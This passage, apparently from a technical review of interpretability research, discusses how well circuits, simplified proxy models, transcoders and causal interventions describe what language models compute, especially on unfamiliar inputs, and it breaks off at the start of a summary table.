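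To find the units involved in each format, the researchers paired every problem with a version that had its signs flipped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They measured how strongly a model preferred its own answer to the first problem over its answer to the second, so the method doesn't require correct answers. A unit's score is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by how sensitive the preference is to that unit. This gives a quick estimate of the effect of swapping the unit's activation. The numeric circuit is the 1% of units with the highest scores when the problems are in digits.

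The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number of distinct units in the two combined. On average, the English circuits had an overlap of 0.145 with the numeric ones, compared with 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. An index of 0.145 means that two circuits of equal size share about a quarter of their units, so even the English circuits were mostly different from the numeric ones. The three languages rank in the same order by accuracy. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the correlation for Italian was not significant. With only 13 models, these correlations could partly reflect some models being better at everything.

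Comparisons between problems within a single model avoid this difficulty. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the units in the numeric circuit, a total they call the loading. Correctly solved problems had higher loadings in every case with at least 30 correct answers. The model almost always failed when the loading was low and succeeded more often when it was high, but a high loading did not guarantee success.

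They also checked that these units affect the answers by running each model on the sign-flipped prompt while giving the numeric circuit its activations from the original prompt. The more this restored the model's preference for its original answer, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The relationship was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much stronger than for randomly chosen units.

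Even so, a simple measure, output entropy, predicted correctness at least as well. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens just before it starts its answer. The table gives the share of the variation in correctness attributed to each predictor in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Format | Numeric circuit loading | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
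| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The loading did at least as well as two probes trained on numeric problems, and it added some information beyond entropy in every format. But entropy is easier to compute, so it is a better starting point for someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust. The circuit is more useful for working out why a model fails, because it shows whether the units that solve problems in digits were involved.

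### Predicting answers and predicting rules

In the bracket networks, some attention patterns predicted a rule even though they worked against it. Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role were more robust predictors than those without one. The two results are compatible because the studies predicted different things.

Li and colleagues used many networks whose rules they knew to predict which rule another network would follow. A by-product of training can predict the rule well if it tends to accompany the same rule in the next network. Huang and colleagues instead predicted one model's individual answers after its prompts had changed. A feature that merely accompanies right answers on the reference prompts may stop doing so on the changed ones. In the indirect-object task, for example, the score of the probe on the last prompt token fell from 0.82 to 0.44, below chance,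 when the question was reworded.

However, the bracket results conflict with Huang and colleagues' broader conclusion that only internal features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The networks that turn statements into questions are a counterexample, because flattening the attention heads that predicted their rule barely changed their answers. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, when researchers partly know how a model does a task, testing whether it still does the task that way usually predicts errors on changed prompts better than a probe fitted to familiar answers.

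### Moving a circuit to other prompts

Counterfactual simulation uses a mechanism found on one set of prompts to judge answers to another. Researchers who publish a circuit for a task often make the stronger assumption that the circuit explains how the model does the task in general. The best-known example is a circuit for the indirect-object task, which Dahiya and Blondin also used. In this task, the prompt mentions Mary and John and then says that John gives a drink to someone, and the model should name Mary.

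In 2023, Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and others published this circuit, which consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million weights. Some heads detect that John occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S is the subject, John) pass this information to the name movers, which copy a name into the output. This steers the name movers away from John, so they copy Mary.

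Newer methods choose individual connections between components automatically. To test a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with activations from a different prompt and measure how much of the model's performance survives:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the average difference between the scores for the right answer and a wrong one, and "empty" means that everything has been replaced. If m is 4 for the model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit separates the answers by a wider margin than the model does.

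Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits stay faithful when the prompts change. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The indirect-object variants included prompts with three people, passive sentences, or labels such as "Person X" instead of names. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5% of a model's connections, then tested it on other variants that differed in one respect. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models, transferring circuits in both directions.

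| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 272 individual transfers, 172 worked. The totals depend heavily on the boxes task, which supplies 101 of the pairs. Its prompts list the object in each box and then ask about one box. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

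Other failures may have been small, because a transfer counted as a failure if the borrowed circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than a noise threshold. Rai and colleagues estimated these thresholds by resampling the test prompts. The median threshold was 5.6 percentage points, and some of those for addition were below 2 points. The estimates also leave out the variation that comes from finding a new circuit on a fresh sample of the same kind of prompt.

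Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two did not work on sums of three. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are stronger evidence that a model handles two variants of a task differently.

High faithfulness doesn't rule out such differences. Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed addition prompts with box prompts and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit consisted almost entirely of connections from the two separate ones, so a circuit can score well on a mixed dataset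 even if it contains two mechanisms. However, when they used a cruder method to find circuits, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes.

### Different connections, same computation

A month later, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that very different circuits can do the same job. The researchers studied copying in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. After a sequence such as `A B C D … A B C`, the model has to predict `D`. They used five sets of prompts, four grouped by how common their words were in the training data and a control set that mixed the four groups. They extracted three circuits per set from each model, 75 in total.

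In the largest model, most of the circuits' apparent specialisation came from variation between extractions. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, and circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39.

The small differences between the bands' circuits hardly affected what the circuits could do. Adding the connections found in only one band's circuit to those shared by all five raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. In every model except the smallest, connections shared by at least three of the five circuits recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the connections shared by all five lacked.

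Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts from different bands, without relying on the circuits. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and this rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points when both prompts came from the same band. They call the result phantom specialization.

The study includes a positive control to check that its test can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant that the model had to copy a token from the prompt. The other meant that it had to look up the final token in a memorised table and ignore everything between the cue and that token. In six of the models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but spared the memorised answers, while ablating the feedforward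 parts of the same layers did the opposite. These models therefore had two largely separate mechanisms.

The circuit tests detected the separation in all six. Overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same cue and 0.21 between circuits for different cues. Circuits for the same cue transferred almost perfectly, while connections specific to one cue gave no benefit on the other. An insensitive test is therefore unlikely to explain the frequency result, although competing mechanisms in a large model may be less cleanly separated than two that researchers trained on purpose. The analysis also treats a connection as the same wherever it operates in the prompt, so it could miss differences between positions.

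The way researchers test a circuit can also make it look more complete than it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, the connections shared by all five sets reached only about 12% accuracy alone. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points.

### Why both results can hold

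The two studies changed their prompts in different ways. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, but tracking three people instead of two, or finding the eighth box instead of the first, may take different steps. Models could plausibly use one mechanism for copying both kinds of word and several for tracking people or finding boxes.

The conclusions also concern different kinds of evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that a difference in connections alone does not establish a difference in mechanism. Rai and colleagues rely mainly on failed transfer, which is a better test. In their data, many circuits look different but still work on each other's prompts. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both.

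The 86 one-way transfers are harder to interpret. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, a gap this size might well have counted as a one-way transfer. But the other tests gave no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms, and the gap probably arose because the rare-word circuits were larger. Rai and colleagues kept all their circuits the same size, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to their results. Extracting several circuits for each variant would show how much of the one-way transfer comes from the circuit search.

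### Errors that circuits leave out

A circuit can also disagree with its model even when the type of prompt stays the same. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. (This is not the Zhang who led the study of practised and unpractised facts.) When the model is wrong, a circuit counts as agreeing only if it gives the same wrong answer.

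GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. The researchers tested the published circuit and three that automated methods had found, replacing everything outside each circuit with average activations. The circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The published circuit matched 15.2% of the errors and, because there are only two names to choose from, gave the right answer on the other 84.8%.

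Errors are so rare in this task that averaging over all prompts hides the problem. The published circuit agrees with the model on nearly 99% of prompts and has a faithfulness of 0.96. Rewording the task for Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the error rate from 2% to 29%, so a circuit that leaves out the causes of errors could predict behaviour much less accurately on changed prompts. Zhang and colleagues did not test this directly.

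Circuits match a model's wrong answers less often than its right ones, and the rarity of errors in the prompts used to find them does not fully explain this. On a set of science questions, a Gemma model got 38% of those prompts wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Some of the gap arises because models often make errors when two answers have nearly equal scores, so a small disturbance can change the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers with similar margins between the scores. For a Llama model on the same questions, agreement on right answers then fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. The gaps in the indirect-object task remained. In a task about completing documentation for computer code, one automated circuit matched a larger share of the errors (69.4%)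 than of the right answers (65.6%).

To find out what the published circuit was missing, the researchers made 63 additions to it, restoring the outputs of attention heads at selected positions. On a new set of 26,000 prompts, this raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit matched from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit matched at most 41.3% of the errors. When it was instead biased towards the repeated name, by an amount that kept agreement on right answers the same, it matched 20.4%. The selected additions therefore contain information about which prompts the model gets wrong, though the resulting circuit is much larger than the original.

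The restored heads caused many of the recovered errors by changing the signal from the S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit. Copying that changed signal into the original circuit was enough to reproduce 120 of the 137 newly matched errors. Part of the cause was the object in the sentence, which should make no difference to who receives it. When the researchers gave the restored heads information from a prompt about giving a snack instead of the original object, such as a bone, the circuit switched back to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they kept the S-inhibition signal fixed during this replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The experiments did not identify which property of the object misled the model.

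## Simplified copies of a network that fail outside the data they were fitted to

A circuit leaves out most of a network but keeps the remaining components as they are. Researchers also simplify the components themselves, for example by compressing the activations that an attention head uses, or by training an easier-to-read replacement for a whole layer. They then study this simplified version, called a proxy model, in place of the original network or layer. Their findings apply to the original only where the proxy agrees with it, and they often check that agreement on the same kind of data they used to build the proxy.

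In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested simplified copies of networks on data the copies were not fitted to. They found that a copy can match the network almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still misrepresent how the network handles new ones.

### Three ways to simplify an attention head

They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Unlike the EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED classifiers, these networks predict the next bracket. After `([`, the only legal closing bracket is `]`, so the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The first layer appeared to compute the depth at each position, and the second layer's head used the depth to find that bracket.

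All three simplifications change only this second head. For every position, the head computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It compares the current position's query with the keys of the positions so far and gives better matches a larger share of its attention.

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the queries and keys they account for. The proxy keeps the top few directions and discards the rest.
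- Clustering sorts the queries and the keys into groups. The proxy replaces each query or key with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention gives all of the head's attention to the position with the best match.

Friedman and colleagues fitted the first two proxies to 1,000 training strings, while one-hot attention needs no data. They then compared each proxy with the original network on three kinds of string, scoring only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their partners.

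| Test strings | Difference from the training strings | Original network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Same order of opening and closing brackets, different bracket types | 100% |
| Unseen structures | New order, same maximum depth | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | Nesting deeper than 10 | About 75% |

They treat the first kind as in-distribution, although these strings are much shorter than the training strings. They test unseen structures of up to 32 brackets separately from longer ones to keep length from distorting the comparison.

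### Underestimating and overestimating the network

With only four SVD directions, the proxy made nearly all the same predictions as the network on seen structures. On unseen structures, the proxy often disagreed with the network, which was still almost perfect. The clustering proxy also matched the network less well on unseen structures and depths. A researcher who trusted either proxy would have expected the network to generalise worse than it did.

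The simplified queries and keys seem to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions. Suppose a proxy selects the most recent opening bracket whose depth is even. In `([{}`, it correctly selects `[`, which is at depth 2, because `{` is at depth 3. This method fails when the string goes two levels deeper and comes back, as in `([{<>}`. The bracket that needs closing is still `[`, but `<` is more recent and has depth 4, so the proxy wrongly predicts `>`.

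The original network sometimes made this mistake too. When it was wrong at shallower depths, its head tended to attend to a bracket two levels too high or too low, and a proxy with eight SVD directions had a similar pattern of errors. But the proxy couldn't explain the network's behaviour at the new depths of 11 and 12, where the proxy did badly and the network often succeeded.

One-hot attention matched the network well on every test except unseen depth, where it was slightly more accurate. The difference was largest at high depths and where the network's head already gave the right bracket the most attention. Suppose the right bracket gets 40% of the attention and six others get 10% each. One-hot attention ignores the six, but in the network their combined influence can outweigh the right bracket's. This simplified copy is closer to the textbook algorithm than the network is, so it hides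 a real weakness in the network.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons why SVD and clustering fail. First, the data used to fit them may lack a feature that matters on new inputs. Adding examples of greater depth could help in that case. Second, the feature may be present but account for so little of the variation that the simplified copy discards it. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because SVD ranks directions by how much variation they account for rather than by how much they matter to the answer.

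### Predicting computer code

To test whether this happens outside artificial languages, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. They simplified one attention head at a time with SVD and measured how often the simplified network agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly.

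Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. It was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. Agreement fell more for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and Java keywords. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head seemed to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

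Part of this gap could arise because the networks are less certain about unfamiliar languages, so a small disturbance changes their predictions more easily. That seems less likely to explain the results on unseen bracket structures, where the original network was nearly always right. The code test also counts only correct predictions, so it doesn't show whether the proxies reproduce the original's mistakes.

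### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

SVD compresses activations that the network has already computed. A transcoder replaces the computation itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed it as a stand-in for a transformer's feedforward, or MLP, layers, which process each position separately. A transcoder has many more units than the layer it replaces, but only a few are active on any input. These units are called features. For an input x, a typical transcoder computes

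output = Σᵢ ReLU(eᵢ · x − bᵢ) dᵢ

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The vector eᵢ determines which inputs activate feature i, bᵢ sets the threshold, and dᵢ is what the feature adds to the output. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the layer's output while using few features at once.

An earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs activations from a few features without modelling how the layer computed them. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that matching the layer's computation matters more with transcoders, which are meant to model it. A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs with easily understood features and still compute them differently, which may give different results on unfamiliar inputs.

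Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

For x = −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4. The training inputs consisted of zeros and random numbers between −1 and 1, and a transcoder trained on them learned almost exactly these two features for each position. Olah then made 5% of the inputs the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder gained a feature of the form

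p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

where λ and b are numbers set by training. This feature recognises p and outputs p. The layer has no such feature, and treats p like any other input.

The transcoder learns the feature because training penalizes active features. The layer's own method uses three features on p, one for each 1 in p, while the new method uses only one. Olah found that the effect depended on the product of how often p was repeated and how strong the penalty was.

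If, for example, λ = 1 and b = 2, the new feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. At p this is 1, which is already the right answer, so the features for the individual numbers must be off there. In Olah's experiment, they had rotated so that they were off at p. One way to turn them off is to replace ReLU(x₁) with ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), and to do the same for x₂ and x₃. The table gives the results for some non-negative inputs with zeros after the third position.

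| First three inputs | Layer's output | Transcoder's output | Features the layer's method uses | Features the transcoder uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

The transcoder is exactly right at p, but its output is half as large as it should be at (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). If nearly all the training inputs have at most one non-zero number or are p itself, errors like the last two barely affect the average error. A trained transcoder would probably rotate its features less than this, because these versions also make mistakes on some negative inputs.

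### Matching the Jacobian

The outputs at p can't reveal the problem, because they are identical. But the transcoder responds differently to small changes around p. A layer's Jacobian is a grid of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. For the first three numbers at p, the two grids are:

| | Layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
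| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the layer, increasing x₁ increases only the first output. In the transcoder, it increases all three. Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty during the transcoder's training:

‖J(layer) − J(transcoder)‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries, which is 6 here. Computing every entry for a real layer would take a lot of computation, so Olah multiplies the difference between the Jacobians by a random vector v and takes the squared length of the result. On average this gives the same penalty, up to a constant. If each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, the result is 12 when all three signs match and 4 otherwise, and the average is 6.

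In the toy problem, Jacobian matching removed the feature for p, though the features for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated. One of the method's several weaknesses is that a transcoder can reduce the Jacobian-matching penalty by using features with large weights that are barely active, which affect the Jacobian a lot but add little to the sparsity penalty. A different measure of sparsity makes this harder to do.

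A perfect match may not be desirable. If a layer spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian will contain weak traces of those things, which a readable proxy should probably leave out. Olah presents all of this as preliminary. A Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes, so two layers whose Jacobians match on the training data may still disagree on inputs far from it.

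### Transcoders in language models

It is harder to tell whether transcoders of language models have this problem, because nobody knows the correct list of features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using a network designed so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The average cosine similarity to the true vectors (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 52.6% higher for the transcoder's vectors than for a sparse autoencoder's. This supports using transcoders rather than autoencoders to study computation, but a relative improvement doesn't show how close the transcoder's vectors were to the true ones.

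In ordinary language models, researchers can compare Jacobians by treating each as one long vector and measuring cosine similarity. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that this similarity appeared to fall as transcoders grew larger in an 18-layer model, so a larger transcoder isn't necessarily a more faithful copy.

They propose replacing transcoder features with a mixture of linear transforms, each active on only some inputs. A transcoder feature always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, while a transform multiplies the input by a matrix and so can handle a family of related cases. For example, transcoders had split addition into separate features for individual sums such as 6 + 9, which misses whatever general method the model uses. The mixtures matched the Jacobian substantially better with the same number of active units. Some of this advantage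 comes from the design, since each active transcoder feature can contribute only one simple pattern to the Jacobian, while a transform can contribute many.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion weights, and found that many features were close copies of single neurons in the original layer. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, these neuron features made up 5.9% of all features but accounted for 57.9% of feature activations. In the largest, they made up 37.1% of features and accounted for 82.8% of activations.

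In one layer of the 4-billion-weight Gemma, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the original's. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. The two small grids above have a similarity of 0.58, but scores from layers of such different sizes aren't directly comparable. Even a perfect set of sparse features might score well below 1, for the reason Olah gives.

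Retraining gave further evidence against the other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed and looked for features that appeared in both. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, and almost half of these were neuron features. In one of their two training methods, the features that did not match neurons also tended to stay close to their random starting values. An explanation that uses such features may partly describe chance effects of the transcoder's training.

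These features may still represent something real. Transcoders had features for particular two-word phrases much more often than the layer had neurons for them. Of the features that best detected each phrase, 75.6% responded most strongly to text containing it, while almost none of the corresponding neurons did. In a small case study, a transcoder also combined several neurons with mixed meanings into a clear feature for the colour red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses features like these.

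### When a transcoder skips a step

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the activations at one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that such a transcoder can turn a multi-step computation into a set of one-step shortcuts.

The researchers built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Its first layer computes the two XORs, and its second combines them. With a strong enough penalty on active features, the cross-layer transcoder used no features in the second layer. It produced both layers' outputs directly from the four inputs, like a lookup table. Its outputs were right on all 16 possible inputs, but its circuit showed the second layer doing nothing, even though removing that layer's only neuron makes the original network fail. A transcoder trained to replace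 each layer separately kept the second step.

Training favours the shortcut because a feature that is already active can add to later layers with almost no extra penalty, while activating another feature incurs a large one. The example may exaggerate the problem, since a lookup table is much less practical with more than 16 inputs. The evidence from real models is indirect. When Gemma 2 completed the text of a common software licence, it appeared from the cross-layer transcoder to have simply memorised the words. Results from separate transcoders for each layer suggested that general features for lists of verbs also contributed. Those features were active on an invented licence too, and changing them altered the verb forms that the model predicted. This favours the second account but doesn't settle the question, because the model's true mechanism is unknown. The difference matters for behaviour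 on unfamiliar inputs because a model that had only memorised the licence would not be expected to handle the invented one well.

Another option is to study the network's own neurons, which avoids training a replacement that could introduce a new mechanism. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation with as few active units as sparse autoencoders do. One objection has been that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

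Using neurons only reduces the problem, because researchers still have to choose which neurons to keep. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in a layer and found that these were a poor replacement for the layer on their own. After they trained a linear correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than with a transcoder, even though the reconstructed activations were less accurate. So a smaller reconstruction error doesn't always mean a better copy of the model's behaviour.

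### Interventions that create unnatural activations

Researchers can check a proxy by making the same change inside the proxy and the network and comparing the results. But changing a network's activations can put it in a state that no real input would produce, as when edits gave Othello-GPT an impossible board. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines when this matters.

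Grant and colleagues' simplest example involves two activations that always lie within a circle of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). If a researcher replaces the first input's second activation with the other input's, the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that swapping single activations can produce a point outside any convex shape except a box aligned with the axes.

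They also measured the effect in Llama models with 7 and 8 billion weights, using three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparison sample of natural activations was. Some unnatural activations are harmless, so conclusions from these methods aren't necessarily wrong.

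Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two activations. Adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other may create a pair that never occurs naturally, but it doesn't change the layer's output. The change would matter only for a claim about one of the two activations. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing 2 to 9 has no effect on them.

An unnatural activation becomes harmful when it triggers a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sorts activations h = (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) into classes A and B. It has three units:

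- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if their sum is above zero. Each class has two natural activations, and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class-B activation should turn it into class A.

| Activation | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
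|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits give the expected answer, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the edit had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising class A.

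The same edit can also have a delayed effect. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. When that number is low, the edited network outputs A as expected. At 0.9 it outputs C, which none of the natural activations would produce at that value. Tests at low values would miss this, and nobody can test every context.

One safeguard they suggest is to move an edited activation to the nearest weighted average of natural ones. In this example, the first edited activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the network no longer answers A. They take this as confirmation that the original change depended on an unnatural activation. But the second edited activation moves to the same point, so the correction also undoes the change that used only unit 1. That point lies halfway between the two class-A activations and never occurs naturally either, so averages of natural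 activations can also be misleading.

### Keeping interventions closer to natural activations

Their main proposal changes how distributed alignment search finds a variable's location. In the price task, a swap might be meant to make the lower-bound check true and the upper-bound check false. The researchers collect natural activations from prompts where the checks already have those values, and average them to get a target, h(target). They then penalise the distance between the target and the activation the swap produces, h(swap):

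½‖h(swap) − h(target)‖² − ½ cos(h(swap), h(target))

The first term measures the distance between the two activations, and the second lowers the penalty when they point in the same direction. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, giving this penalty a small weight made the swapped activations more natural without reducing interchange intervention accuracy.

Grant and colleagues tested out-of-distribution performance only on artificial activations with two known variables and ten classes. They located the variables using one group of classes, then tested the swaps on another group with different spacing. Training with a version of the penalty applied to each variable separately worked better on the new group than the usual method, which uses only the network's answers. Across runs, more unnatural swaps in training correlated with lower accuracy on the new group (R² = 0.73).

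The method needs a correct causal model to choose the natural activations, and it discourages harmless departures from them as well as harmful ones. Grant and colleagues have no reliable general way to distinguish the two. They recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and test the intervention in several contexts.

### Two subcircuits of the same network

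A very small network shows how the choice of inputs and interventions can change which explanation looks best. It computes XOR with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Like the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied, it has several subcircuits that give the correct output on all four inputs. Neither noisy inputs nor stretched ones, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1), clearly separated the best two subcircuits.

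That network had seen noisy inputs during training. When the experimenters trained another one almost without noise, one subcircuit matched it better on noisy inputs and another on stretched ones. The two subcircuits could give very different answers away from the four original inputs. Calling one subcircuit the best therefore meant little without specifying the inputs, as with language-model circuits that work on one kind of prompt and not another.

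The experimenters then intervened on the network trained with noise. When they changed neurons that the network shared with a subcircuit, keeping the values within their normal range, one of the two best subcircuits followed the network slightly more closely than the other. Setting the same neurons to extreme values was uninformative, since most subcircuits passed, probably because each neuron's output levels off at high and low values. Setting neurons outside the subcircuits to extreme values changed the network's answers in ways that neither of the two best subcircuits could predict. Both may leave out something important, or the intervention may be harmful in the way Grant and colleagues describe. To decide, one would need to know whether any real input could push those neurons that far.

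## What it can mean that a model has learned something

The two best subcircuits of the XOR network both gave the right answers on its four original inputs, and which one described the network better depended on the test. Similarly, whether the statement "this network has learned XOR" is true depends on what it means, and it can mean at least six different things. In the table, X stands for a rule or an algorithm.

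| Claim | What it says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar answers | The network gives X's answers on inputs from its training distribution | Errors on fresh inputs of that kind, above a stated rate |
| Wider answers | It gives X's answers on a larger, stated set, such as all strings of up to 1,000 bits | Errors in that set, above a stated rate |
| Readable variables | A stated type of probe can read X's intermediate quantities from the activations on stated inputs | The probe does no better than one trained on the raw inputs or on an untrained network |
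| Causal variables | On stated inputs, changing the activations that encode a quantity changes the output as X predicts | The output stays the same or changes in some other way |
| Matching steps | Each step of X corresponds to part of the network, and every combination of interventions on stated inputs has matching effects | A combination whose effects differ |
| Easy transfer | With a stated kind of further training, the network learns stated new tasks built on X faster than a comparison network | No advantage over the comparison network |

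A rule such as EQUAL-COUNT does not specify any intermediate quantities to look for, so testing the claims about variables and steps requires first proposing an algorithm that computes the rule.

Some of these claims hold for the copying network from the two-bit example, and others don't. The network copies ordinary bits perfectly but fails on the fainter bits, 0 and 0.4, because its threshold is 0.5. Its weighted sum still equals the value of the first bit, so a probe trained on the fainter bits can read that bit perfectly. But the bit has no effect on the output for these inputs, since swapping the sum between two of them never changes it. Transfer should be easy, because lowering the threshold to 0.2 fixes the network. Whether the network has "learned to copy" therefore depends on which claim is meant and which inputs are used.

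The next table gives scores for the main cases. A dash means none of the studies discussed so far tested the claim, and the less definite entries are judgements.

| Case | X | Familiar answers | Wider answers | Readable variables | Causal variables | Matching steps | Easy transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
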